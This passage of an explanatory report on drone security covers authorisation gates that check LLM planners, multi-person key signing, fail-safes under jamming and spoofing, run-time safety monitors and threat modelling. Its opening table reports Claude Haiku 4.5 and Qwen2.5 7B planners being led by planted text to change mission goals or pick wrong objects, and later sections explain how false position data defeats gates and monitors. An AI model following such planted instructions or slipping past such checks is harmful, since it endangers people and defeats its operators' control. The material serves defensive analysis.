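| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prepared | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prepared | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

The planners' behaviour varied greatly with the type of change. With the prepared text, Claude Haiku 4.5 never changed the mission's goal, but it picked the wrong object in all ten trials designed to cause that error. Qwen2.5 7B changed the goal and picked the wrong object every time. Neither model ever switched on a tool that the mission had not granted. An owner who relied on the planner's own resistance would have to retest it for each model and each kind of attack, but the gate's rules were the same for both models.

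The gate is an ordinary program that compares fields, so it should reject a wrong destination every time. The 109 rejections show only that the program worked on these examples and that the software had put the planners' answers into the right fields. The researchers call their results preliminary and say they are not claiming 100% security. They have not yet connected the system to a full simulator or a moving robot.

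There is less evidence on whether the gate would wrongly refuse the owner. It accepted all seven legitimate actions, but if those were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true refusal rate as high as about 41%. The paper does not report separately how often the gate accepted a newly signed destination, which is the case that matters most for recalling or redirecting a drone.

The trials also exposed a mistake in one mission. The robot was supposed to return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but nobody had written that condition into the signed mission. The gate could enforce only what was in the signed mission, so it accepted an unjustified return that the planner proposed. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

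### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a mission, but not that the mission is right. An operator may confirm the wrong address, or a dishonest operator may sign a harmful order. A malicious program on the ground station could also change the destination just before the mission is signed, as in the earlier example of the police drone and the car park. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that the software preparing the mission is trustworthy, so their proofs do not cover this attack.

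False position data can defeat the gate without changing the mission. Suppose a drone may release a parcel only within 50 m of a clinic, and a slow spoofing attack has shifted its position estimate by 90 m. The drone could be 90 m from the clinic while its estimate puts it directly above, so the gate would allow the release. The same error could make the gate refuse when the drone was above the clinic. The paper gives the example of a robot that is in Room 103 while its software places it in Room 101. It recommends combining several sensors and keeping separate low-level safety limits.

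Camera recognition leaves a similar gap. A signed mission may tell a drone to follow a particular patrol car, but the drone still has to recognise that car. If somebody puts the police department's name on another vehicle, as Burbano and colleagues did in *CHAI*, the software may record it as the authorised one, and the gate would then accept it as a match for the mission.

The gate also does not choose between options that the mission permits. If a drone may land on either of two roofs, a false sign can still lead the planner to choose the crowded one, and only the safety gate could stop the landing. The operator could permit just one roof, but the drone would then need a new signature if that roof were blocked. A narrow mission leaves an intruder fewer options to exploit but requires more help from the owner. It may suit a hospital delivery better than a search for a missing person, in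 which the drone has to respond to what it finds.

An intruder who only wants to stop the machine may still succeed. If the notice keeps causing the planner to propose Station 103, the gate will keep rejecting the plan and the medicine will not arrive. Chepuri and Srivastava list false warnings that delay a robot as an attack, but their proofs do not guarantee that the robot will finish its task.

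### Requiring more than one person

A second approval can protect against a stolen key or one dishonest operator. In AuthGuard-R, the number of approvals depends on the risk. One operator's approval may be enough for a trip along a public corridor, while entering a restricted area may also need a supervisor's. Handling hazardous material may require approval from a set number of people in a group, such as any two of three.

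One way to enforce this is to split a signing key into shares. The simplest method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. Three people receive the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The people with 10 and 16 can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its height at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. One person alone cannot find the secret, because lines through a single point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. In a threshold signature, the shareholders produce one signature together without assembling the whole key.

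The designers of American nuclear weapons faced a similar problem earlier, since a weapon had to always work when the proper authority ordered its use and never work otherwise. The United States therefore fitted many weapons with coded locks and required two people to be present for sensitive work. In missile control centres, two officers had to turn keys that were too far apart for one person to reach both. Each added lock or person made unauthorised use harder, but could also fail when a real order came.

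A calculation with invented figures shows how the two requirements pull against each other. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of getting any one person's key or share, and each person has a 10% chance of being out of reach when the owner needs an approval:

| Approvals needed | Intruder can approve an order | Owner cannot get approval |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with nobody else able to approve | 1% | 10% |
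| Both of two people | 0.01% | 19% |
| Any two of three people | 0.03% | 2.8% |

Requiring approval from both of two people makes an intruder's task 100 times harder but nearly doubles the chance that the owner cannot change the mission. Compared with relying on one person, requiring approval from any two of three makes the intruder's task harder and the owner less likely to be locked out. These comparisons hold only if the failures are independent. If all three people approve orders on the same infected ground station, one intruder may be able to misuse all three shares.

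The number of approvals can also depend on how much harm a false order would do. One person might be allowed to recall an armed drone, while two would have to approve a new target. An intruder with a single stolen key could then waste a mission by sending the drone home but could not redirect its weapon. This eases the dilemma because the owner's most urgent correction is often to stop the drone, which would need only one approval.

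Waiting for people to approve an action will probably take longer than checking their signatures, as Chepuri and Srivastava point out. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 900 m during a one-minute wait, and a vehicle it is following may turn off the road. Supervisors could approve some low-risk actions in advance, but broad approvals that anyone could reuse would give an intruder more freedom. For dangerous actions, Chepuri and Srivastava tie each approval to one action, the current situation and an expiry time, so a late approval may no longer be valid. If the command link fails during the wait, the approval cannot reach the drone.

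## What should a drone do when its link is lost or its data look false?

A drone should choose the response that does the least harm if the alarm is false or if an enemy set it off on purpose. For a drone over a crowd, that usually means moving clear of the people before descending. An armed drone near a border should block its weapon first and then decide where to fly. Both responses are harder if the drone no longer has a reliable position.

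A lost command link and a false position need different responses. If only the link has failed, the drone can fly a stored route home. Trying to follow that route with a false position would take it off course, but a pilot who still has a link can ignore the map and steer by the camera.

A drone without a fail-safe can also respond badly to a lost link. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024) describes tests on the Crazyflie, a tiny research drone with no safe mode. Jamming its link during an autonomous flight made it crash. Under manual control, it kept following its last command until a new one arrived.

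### An unarmed police drone over a crowd

In the table below, an alarm is true if somebody is jamming or spoofing the drone and false if nobody is. "Disarm" means to stop the motors, as it usually does for small drones.

| Response | Harm if the alarm is true | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The drone may film the wrong street or hit a building | None |
| Hover | With a false position, it drifts; with a jammed link, it stays above people until the battery runs low | The police lose time and battery power |
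| Return | With a false position, it flies to the wrong place | The police lose their view of the crowd |
| Land | It may come down on people | It may come down on people for no reason |
| Disarm | It falls on people | It falls on people for no reason |
| Destroy itself | Debris falls on people | Debris falls on people for no reason |

Stopping the motors is a terrible choice here even if the alarm is true. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that falls from 60 m hits the ground at

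√(2 × 9.8 × 60) ≈ 34 m/s, or about 123 km/h.

Self-destruction would add debris and help the police very little. If they fear someone will steal the footage, the drone can erase it. Shrestha and colleagues list deleting sensitive flight data among possible emergency procedures.

*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) proposes a gentler way to end a flight, using a device that cuts the propellers shorter. The drone then sinks at a controlled speed even at full throttle, and a pilot who still has some control can guide it away from people. A false alarm would ruin a set of propellers, but a fall from 60 m would do much more damage.

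Returning home gets the drone away from the crowd, but it often goes wrong even without an attacker. The same paper reports that the return function was the most common cause of drones flying away in the online discussions it reviewed. Impatient owners took off before the drone had saved its new home position, so it headed for an earlier take-off point that might be several states away. Forum complaints are not a representative sample, but the fault is plausible.

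If a drone cannot trust its sensors, *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security and privacy, suggests that it could retrace its flight by performing the opposite of each recorded command, from the last to the first. The survey offers this only as a hypothesis, and wind is an obvious problem. A drone that pushed into a headwind on the way out would push just as hard with the wind behind it on the way back, and overshoot. After five minutes of outward flight in a steady 2 m/s wind, it would miss its starting point by

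2 × 2 m/s × 300 s = 1,200 m.

A better plan for most police drones is to choose a clear landing place beside the crowd before take-off. If the link fails, the drone can hover briefly in case the link recovers, then go there. If its position data look false, the drone should use its camera to find the landing place, or let the pilot find it.

### An armed drone near a border

For an armed drone, "disarm" here means making the weapon unable to go off while the motors keep running.

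| Response | Harm if the alarm is true | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | It may cross the border and strike the wrong country | None beyond the strike its owner ordered |
| Hover or circle | It stays within the enemy's reach and may run out of fuel with live explosives on board | It wastes fuel, and the target may move |
| Return | With a false position, it may carry a live weapon over a neighbouring country | The strike does not happen |
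| Land | The enemy or a neighbouring country may find live explosives | The owner loses the drone and leaves live explosives behind |
| Disarm the weapon | The drone may still crash, and the enemy may recover it | The strike does not happen |
| Destroy itself | It explodes wherever it really is, perhaps over a town | The owner loses a working drone, with the same danger to people below |

Continuing the mission does no harm if the alarm is false, but it can be disastrous if the alarm is true. On 25 March 2026, a drone entered Latvia from Russia and exploded in the Krāslava region. Military Times reported that radar had detected it about ten minutes before impact. That would have been plenty of time for the drone to disarm its weapon, if it could tell that it was over the wrong country.

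Disarming the weapon is the best first step because if the alarm is false, only the strike is lost. But a disarmed aircraft can still cause harm. According to Shrestha and colleagues, an S-100 surveillance drone crashed into its ground control vehicle during a 2012 test flight in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military reportedly investigated whether North Korean interference with GPS had caused the crash.

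A commander may still object to this fail-safe. If a drone disarms itself whenever its satellite signal looks wrong, the enemy can disarm it by jamming or spoofing that signal. Russia does both around its ports, so Ukraine could lose most of its strikes there. Limiting the fail-safe to a strip along the border would help, but the drone would then have to detect when it had reached the strip.

Distance from the border protects people without relying on any sensor. After a drone was shot down over Estonia in May, Estonia's defence minister told Ukraine to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", according to WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026). But the ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk are close to Estonia and Finland, so a detour cannot keep the last part of the flight far from the border. A Ukrainian official told the Kyiv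 Independent that Kyiv was in daily contact with its Baltic allies about the incidents and possible preventive measures, but would not describe the measures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Ukrainian drones have a fail-safe for this situation.

### How an attacker can use a fail-safe

An attacker who knows how a drone responds to a lost link or a sensor reading can trigger that response on purpose. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) gives two examples. If a drone hovers when it loses its link, jamming holds it in place and makes it easier to shoot down or capture. If a military drone destroys itself when its sensors indicate capture, false sensor data can make it do so in mid-flight.

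A Ukrainian officer describes doing something similar to Russian drones. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) includes an interview with the officer, call sign "Secret", whose unit helps to protect Kyiv. He said that some drones, when jammed, turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal, then fly forward again when the jamming stops. By switching its transmitter on and off, his unit can keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. Other drones keep flying despite the jamming. This is one unit's account, with no figures for how often the method works, but the method requires only jamming and a predictable fail-safe.

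The circling would stop if the drone counted its lost connections and went home for good after the third, but the unit could then send it home with only three bursts of noise. Changing the rule changes what the attacker can make the drone do, and adding randomness would make the drone less predictable for its owner too. It therefore makes sense to treat every fail-safe as an order the enemy can give, and to install only those whose results the owner could accept at any point in the flight. Self-destruction fails that test if the drone might be over a city. Returning home mostly passes, although a suspect with a jammer could use it to get rid of a police camera.

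An attacker can also send the drone false data once its fail-safe has started. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran captured the RQ-170 this way. The KAIST researchers matched their spoofing method to each type of fail-safe.

For a time, Secret's unit also sent drones a forged command to reconnect to their operator. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. Authentication would have stopped the forged command, but it does not prevent jamming.

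Some fail-safes go wrong even when no one attacks the drone. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for logic errors in PX4 and ArduPilot. One model read the code and proposed a flaw, another wrote a test and ran it in a simulator, and a third checked the flight log for the predicted fault. The researchers then checked the results by hand and confirmed 105 previously unknown flaws.

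In one of them, an operator tells a PX4 drone to pause and its mode changes to "Hold", but the drone keeps flying to the next waypoint. In another, someone moves the home position into a no-fly zone during the flight, and the drone later returns to it without checking. An intruder who could send orders might make that change and then jam the link. The total of 105 is a poor measure of the danger, because some of the flaws are minor and the researchers tested them only in simulation. These two flaws do suggest that developers should test fail-safes in combination, since both depend on how separate parts of the software interact.

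### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that a fleet of police drones flies for 10,000 hours and somebody spoofs them in 10 of those hours. A detector catches 95% of the spoofed hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the clean ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share of alarms that are real = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

About ten alarms in eleven are false, even though the detector seems good. There are so many more clean hours than spoofed ones that a 1% error in the clean hours swamps the real attacks. The next table shows what happens when one of the assumptions changes:

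| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| The detector catches only 27% of attacks | 2.7 | 99.9 | 3% |
| False alarms occur in 0.1% of clean hours | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| Two independent detectors must agree | 9.0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Spoofing occurs in half of all hours | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

The 27% comes from *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024), which emulated attacks on the sensor data that reach a drone's autopilot. When the attack replaced the data with random values, the autopilot's fail-safe detected it in 27% of cases. Detection took 1.76 seconds on average, and the drone still crashed. When the data stopped arriving altogether, the fail-safe never detected the attack and the drone crashed every time. These were not satellite spoofing attacks, so the 27% doesn't measure how well a spoofing detector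 works, but it shows that 95% may be too high.

Requiring two detectors to agree is the most useful change in the table, but they have to be independent. Two programs that read the same satellite receiver may both raise a false alarm when a tall building reflects the signal. A camera and a satellite receiver are less likely to fail together.

The original figures give 99.9 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 10.5 false alarms for every true one. An automatic response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 10.5 times as much harm in a real attack as it causes in a false alarm. Landing on a crowd is very unlikely to meet that standard. Warning the pilot and holding position by camera easily could, because they do almost no harm. The drone should therefore take low-risk, reversible steps at the first alarm and wait for independent confirmation before making a forced landing.

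Near the front in Ukraine, the same calculation can give the opposite result. If spoofing is present half the time, nearly every alarm is real, so it makes sense for a drone to ignore satellite signals as soon as they look wrong. It would not make sense to abandon the mission at every alarm, because the drone would then abandon about half its missions.

### A simple monitor that can overrule the controller

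A drone's controller may be too complicated to prove safe, for example if it is a neural network. Run-time assurance adds a much simpler program that checks the controller's commands during the flight and overrides them only when the drone is about to cross one of its limits. Engineers can then concentrate on verifying the simpler program instead of the whole controller.

The limits can cover area, time and the use of a weapon. A monitor might allow an armed drone to release its weapon only under this rule:

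release = inside the target area AND before the deadline AND operator's approval still valid

The monitor would then block a release in the wrong place, even if a planner had misread a sign or a model had a backdoor.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor of this kind on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break its limits, standing in for a controller that nobody could trust. The monitor kept predicting what would happen if it started a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180°. From this it calculated h, the smallest safety margin along the predicted path, and then blended the two sets of commands:

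command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

β sets how sharply the monitor takes over. If the margin is in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup has less than 1% of the control at a margin of 10 seconds, 37% at 2 seconds and all of it at zero. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The pilot loses control gradually and gets it back after turning away from the limit.

In September 2024, the aircraft completed 14 test points in five flights, and the researchers count all 14 as successes. The monitor kept the aircraft on the permitted side of a geofence and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In one test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits over ten minutes. The force on the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the monitor used a simplified model of the controls. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude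 limits. In earlier work, a similar monitor stopped a quadcopter flying at more than 100 km/h before it reached a geofence.

This is strong evidence that a monitor can contain a reckless controller on a real aircraft. Singletary runs a company that turns this research into products, so an independent test would be useful. The flights did not include a weapon-release limit or false navigation data.

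False position data can defeat such a monitor, as they can the authorisation gate in the previous section, because the monitor calculates its margins from the aircraft's own measurements. Suppose a drone is 60 m from a fence, but spoofing has shifted its position estimate 90 m further away. The monitor calculates a distance of 150 m and lets the drone fly on, and the drone can end up 90 m beyond the fence. If spoofing instead shifts the estimate towards the fence, the monitor may overrule a pilot who is doing nothing wrong and turn the drone away, so a spoofer could use the fence to steer the drone.

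*GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) describes a fence that relies on GPS to find its boundary and would be especially exposed to false signals. In simulation, a drone begins to descend 1 km from the boundary and lands exactly on it, at any speed from 5 to 50 m/s. If false signals made the drone appear 1 km closer to the boundary than it was, it would land 1 km early, perhaps among the people the fence is meant to protect.

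A geofence also depends on correct software. Liang and colleagues found that PX4 did not reliably recheck a loaded mission after an operator added a no-fly zone, so the drone could fly into the new zone. In a narrow corridor between two no-fly zones, the software could steer the drone out of one zone and into the other, then back again.

Other limits can rely on other sensors. A barometer can enforce a maximum height, and an onboard timer can enforce a deadline. The timer should not take its time from satellites. Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa* reports that Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, said Russia also transmits dates that are wrong by years or even decades, which can make a computer freeze or restart. For a weapon, the monitor could block release unless the satellite position agrees with the position found by matching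 the camera picture to a stored map. This would also block some genuine strikes because of fog or an outdated map.

### Is more autonomy the cure?

The best argument for drones that need less contact with their operators is that a radio intruder cannot take over a command link that does not exist. Drones guided by fibre-optic cable also have no radio link, but a pilot flies them throughout and can call off an attack at the last moment. They are therefore not autonomous, though people often group them with drones that are.

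Fiber-optic drones can strike more than 30 km away. Russia first used them on a large scale in its Kursk region in August 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Ukrainian troops there depended on a single supply road, and Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia. The article says the drones contributed to this but does not separate their effect from that of the rest of the fighting.

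Ukraine has since adopted fiber-optic drones in large numbers, which suggests that the cable works. Its armed forces received 374,000 through the main state contracts in 2025, and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026, according to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones*. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that by September they made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth.

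The cable has drawbacks too. In Novyny.LIVE's *Hunting drones*, Yaroslav Filimonov, who heads the Ukrainian company Kvertus, writes that cable drones did not replace radio-controlled ones in 2025. He mentions their cost, the weight of the spool, the risk of snagging and poor manoeuvrability in towns. His company makes electronic warfare equipment, so it benefits if drones keep using radio, but fibre prices support his point about cost. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine*, citing the Financial Times, reports that good fibre rose from about $4 to nearly $30 per km. The cable for a 30 km drone can therefore cost nearly $1,000, and some makers are turning to wireless control or to Starlink terminals at about $300. Safronov's *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (2026) reports that a Chinese company sells reels of up to 100 km in Russia. At $30 per km,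 a 100 km reel would cost $3,000.

Onboard vision is a real step towards autonomy. In the most limited form, a person chooses the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. At 25 m/s, the last 500 m takes 20 seconds, which may be the only time the operator can't recall the drone. A drone that flies 500 km at 180 km/h without a link cannot be recalled for nearly three hours. In that time, a ceasefire could begin or a bus full of civilians could stop beside the target.

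According to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, a Ukrainian defence adviser warned in October that Russia has also given some of its long-range Geran drones stored images of the terrain to navigate by. These drones depend less on satellite signals, which Ukraine can disrupt, so false satellite positions should be less useful to a defender. But they rely more on their cameras, which printed patterns and decoys can mislead. If Kairišs was right about the oil depot at Rēzekne, recognition software has already picked targets in the wrong country without anyone attacking the software.

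Other Russian drones show why an army might want a link even on a drone that can fly without one. Filimonov writes that Ukrainians found cameras, antennas and modems on downed Shahed drones in the second half of 2025. The drones relay data along a chain, so an operator can steer the last drones in it, and Russia has used this to hit moving trains. The older Shaheds had no link to attack, but they could reach only fixed coordinates. Russia seems to have decided that control was worth the added risk of attacks on the link. Filimonov also says that Russia is adding protection against forged commands to its radio links, which reduces the risk of takeover while letting operators keep control.

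In the long term, Faragher also prefers to protect the signals, using smart antennas that filter out false ones. These antennas are still expensive, but he expects prices to fall.

For an army that faces constant jamming, giving up control for the last 20 seconds is often reasonable, but it still needs a person to choose the target and a release rule that does not depend on satellites alone. A police force has much less to gain because attacks on its drones are probably rare, and an officer who sees the drone heading for a crowd needs to be able to stop it.

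## How do analysts estimate the risk of a takeover?

Analysts list the ways an outsider could take over a drone, judge how hard each would be, and test the most worrying ones. Some also assign each a probability, but these figures are mostly guesses because so few takeovers are known. The methods are more useful for deciding which defence to improve next than for predicting how often attacks will succeed.

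### Deciding what to protect, and from whom

Analysts usually start with a threat model, which sets out what they want to protect, who might attack it, what access the attacker has and what counts as failure. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* gives a short one for the Crazyflie, a tiny drone. The attacker is within about 1 km of the drone, in direct line of sight, and cannot touch it, but can buy the same model to practise on. The attacker wants to disrupt the mission, so jamming and hijacking both count as successes.

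For a police drone, failure might mean losing the aircraft, losing the secrecy of its video or following the wrong car. The militants who watched Predator video in Iraq breached its secrecy without taking an aircraft or changing its target, so an analyst who counted only lost drones would have recorded no failure.

Whether a defence looks sound can depend on what access analysts assume an attacker has. The HACMS helicopter withstood attackers inside its computer system, but *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the helicopter's design does not stop a disgruntled employee from sending harmful, correctly authenticated orders. Another design, DATUM, resists such orders but is vulnerable to anyone who takes over the drone's drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as its radio. The paper's threat model is an attacker who controls both the ground station and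 a driver, because that attacker could sabotage a drone that had only one of these defences.

### A checklist of six threats

Once the threat model is clear, a checklist helps analysts avoid overlooking whole types of attack. Microsoft developed a popular one, STRIDE, named after the initials of six threats. Here it is for a police drone:

| Threat | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be somebody or something else | An intruder's transmitter passes for the pilot's controller |
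| Tampering | Altering data or software | Somebody changes the waypoints stored on the ground station |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | A pilot who flew over a private garden blames a radio fault |
| Information disclosure | Revealing something to a person with no right to it | A suspect watches the drone's video |
| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | A jammer cuts the command link |
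| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | An officer allowed only to watch the video gains the power to send orders |

In *How to Analyze the Cyber Threat from Drones* (2020), published by the research organisation RAND, Best, Schmid and colleagues consider repudiation the least relevant of the six to drones. That seems too dismissive for police forces and armies, which may have to prove who ordered a flight. The Baltic investigations showed how hard it can be to work out what happened to a drone without good records.

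A single attack can involve several of the threats. The RAND report by Best and colleagues describes four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who spent a month looking for weaknesses in a DJI Phantom 3 Standard. Poor password security gave them full access to the drone's files, and they could delete some while it was flying. The report classes this as information disclosure, elevation of privilege and tampering.

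STRIDE also gives little detail about how an attack works, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes. A false satellite signal and a forged order both count as spoofing, although only the forged order changes the drone's goal. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists digital signatures among the remedies for spoofing, but signing the operator's orders would help only against the forged order.

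Some newer versions try to make the checklist more precise or quicker to use. In *xT-STRIDE threat model for unmanned air vehicle security*, Yerden, Senol and colleagues (2025) add a trust level for each component so that analysts can concentrate on parts without built-in security. They evaluated the method only in theory, by comparing one drone design at two trust levels. The version with more trusted parts had fewer threats, as one would expect from the method's assumptions.

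Grofsky (2025) used a language model to write more than 8,000 threats for 15 case studies, one of them a drone service, and compared them with 243 threats written by experts. The tool matched 85.4% of its threats to a public catalogue of attackers' known techniques. Such a tool could help a small police force without a security specialist. But checking its threats against experts' lists and catalogues cannot reveal an attack that all of them have missed.

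### Drawing the routes to one outcome

An attack tree starts from something the attacker wants and works backwards through the ways to get it. This one is for an outsider who wants to choose a drone's destination. Any one of the four routes is enough, but every step on that route has to succeed:

- **Navigation:** get within range, capture the satellite receiver, and steer the drone to the chosen place.
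- **Link:** reach the command link, and send an order that the drone accepts.
- **Software:** get into the ground station, the drone's software or a trained model, and use that access to change where the drone flies.
- **Camera:** learn how the drone uses its camera, and show it something that leads it to the chosen place.

The tree is about where the drone ends up, so it includes attacks that change the goal and attacks that only mislead the drone. *A systematic approach towards GNSS receiver vulnerability analysis* (Maarse, 2016) uses an extended version called an attack-defence tree, which also shows the defences against each attack.

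If an analyst has a probability for each step, the tree shows how to combine them. Suppose that over a year there is a 50% chance that an intruder with false navigation signals gets within range of a police drone. If so, there is a 40% chance of capturing the receiver, and after that a 10% chance of steering the drone to the chosen place. The chance for the whole route is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%.

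Let the link route have a 1% chance and the software route 0.5%, and suppose this drone does not use its camera to decide where to fly. These figures are all invented. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965,

which leaves about a 3.5% chance that at least one succeeds. The same calculation shows how much the owner gains by closing one route completely:

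| Route closed | Remaining chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Software | 3.0% |
| Link | 2.5% |
| Navigation | 1.5% |

A perfectly secure link would still leave more than two-thirds of the risk. The assumption of independence makes little difference here. If the same intruder tended to succeed by several routes at once, the total would be lower than 3.5%, but no lower than the 2% for navigation alone.

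The outcome at the top of the tree matters much more. If the intruder only wants to disrupt the mission, capturing the receiver may be enough, and the chance for the navigation route rises from 2% to 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) rates three attacks as highly feasible in its drone tree. Interference with the gyroscope makes the drone unstable, false satellite signals stop its camera from aiming properly, and altered position messages make a swarm arrive late for a rescue. All three lead to disruption, so we can infer little from their high ratings about an intruder's chance of choosing the destination.

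Nobody has good data for most of these probabilities. ASSURE (2021), a university group that does research for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that data on drone hazards and accidents in general were scarce, and recommended a risk assessment method that needs little data. Best and colleagues do not estimate likelihoods.

A rough figure can still be useful if the decision does not depend on its exact value. If the navigation route has a 6% chance instead of 2%, the total rises to about 7.4%, but navigation is still the best route to close. But if the chance is only 0.2%, the owner should secure the link first.

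### When one key opens every drone

Independence matters much more for a fleet. Suppose one police force has 100 drones, each with its own key, and another has 100 drones that share one key. Each key has a 1% chance of being stolen during the year, and a thief with a key takes over every drone that uses it.

| | 100 separate keys | One common key |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones lost | 100 × 1% = 1 | 1% × 100 = 1 |
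| Chance of losing none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | Practically zero | 1% |

The averages are the same, but only the force with the common key has a real chance of losing its whole fleet in one day. That force will also lose nothing in 99 years out of 100, so it would learn very little about the danger from several years without a loss.

A 1% chance may be too low for the common key, because every drone carries a copy. If each of the 100 drones independently has a 1% chance of giving up its key, the chance that at least one does is

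1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The force would then have a 63% chance of losing all 100. The Unitree robots had this weakness because their software all contained the same key. Separate keys don't help if an attacker can steal them all at once, for example from one poorly protected server.

### An opponent who can change plans

These calculations treat an intruder as a chance event, rather like bad weather. That makes sense for accidents, which engineers study with a similar diagram called a fault tree. In Project Altiscope's *Using Fault Trees to Compute UAV Mission Risk*, weather, electrical systems and maintenance had the greatest influence on whether a drone lost control and crashed. Strengthening the propellers does not make a battery fault more likely, but securing the command link may lead an intruder to try false navigation signals instead.

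The main objection to putting probabilities on attacks is that a thinking opponent has no fixed chance of using a route, because the choice depends partly on the defences. In the example above, closing the link would cut the risk to 2.5% only if everyone who would have attacked the link gave up. If some switched to another route, the risk would be higher.

Analysts can rank the routes to a takeover by their cost to the attacker. A route's cost is the total cost of its steps, and an attacker who cares only about money will choose the cheapest route. Suppose that taking over a drone costs $2,000 through the link, $30,000 through navigation and $200,000 through software. If the owner makes the link cost $100,000 to attack, the cost of the cheapest takeover rises from $2,000 to $30,000. Strengthening the link further would not raise that figure unless an attack through navigation also cost more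 than $100,000.

It is easier to estimate what an attack requires than how often attacks happen, because researchers can record the equipment, time and skill involved. Best and colleagues found that most of the documented attacks they examined jammed a drone or imitated a trusted signal, and that most did not need much sophistication. One used a $35 computer designed for teaching. These documented attacks show what is possible, but not how often criminals do it, since researchers choose what to study and publish.

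Attackers consider more than money when choosing an attack. A spy may pay more for an attack that nobody notices, and some attackers will look beyond the computer systems. JAPCC's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems in Contested Environments*, a study by a military research centre, notes that an enemy may prefer to attack a drone's personnel. An attack tree limited to radio and software would omit such attacks.

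### A published ranking, and what it missed

Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi (2017), in *The Vulnerable Architecture of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, analysed large military drones such as the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk. They divided the system into a control centre, a satellite and the aircraft. Instead of calculating probabilities, they estimated the least capable kind of attacker who could carry out each of five attacks:

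| Attack | Least capable attacker | Historical example they give |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the drone's video | An individual | Insurgents watching Predators; US and British agencies watching Israeli drones |
| Watch the video and block it | An individual or terrorist organisation | None |
| Watch the video and replace it with false footage | A company | None |
| Send false satellite navigation signals | A state | Iran's claim about the RQ-170 |
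| Hack the control centre's computers | A state | The infection at Creech |

The ranking helps a defender because every company and state can also carry out any attack that an individual can. The insurgents' software cost $25.95, which an individual could afford. The analysis also covers motives. Militants trying to escape from a drone may only need to block its video briefly. Militants protecting a building cannot move it, so they have more reason to send the drone to the wrong place.

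Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi left out drones under 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), arguing that elaborate defences would spoil the advantages of a light, cheap machine. They assumed that small drones did not carry missiles on targeted killing missions, which was more reasonable in 2017 than it is now, when soldiers in Ukraine attach grenades to consumer drones. They also left out the stations that launch and recover large drones, because they thought an enemy was more likely to attack these physically.

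The article's biggest gap on takeovers is that none of the five attacks is a forged order sent over the satellite link. It discusses malicious orders only as something that malware in the control centre might send. It also does not cover altered software updates or objects placed in front of the camera.

The claim that only a state can use false navigation signals is doubtful. The White Sands team had moved a civilian drone with such signals five years earlier, and in the article's own explanation of the RQ-170 capture, jamming was used to get round the military signal's encryption. It might still take a state to track a stealth aircraft.

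The Creech example does not fit its ranking well either. The Air Force described the infection as common malware on a support network. Getting that program onto the base did not require a state, though turning an infection into control of an aircraft might.

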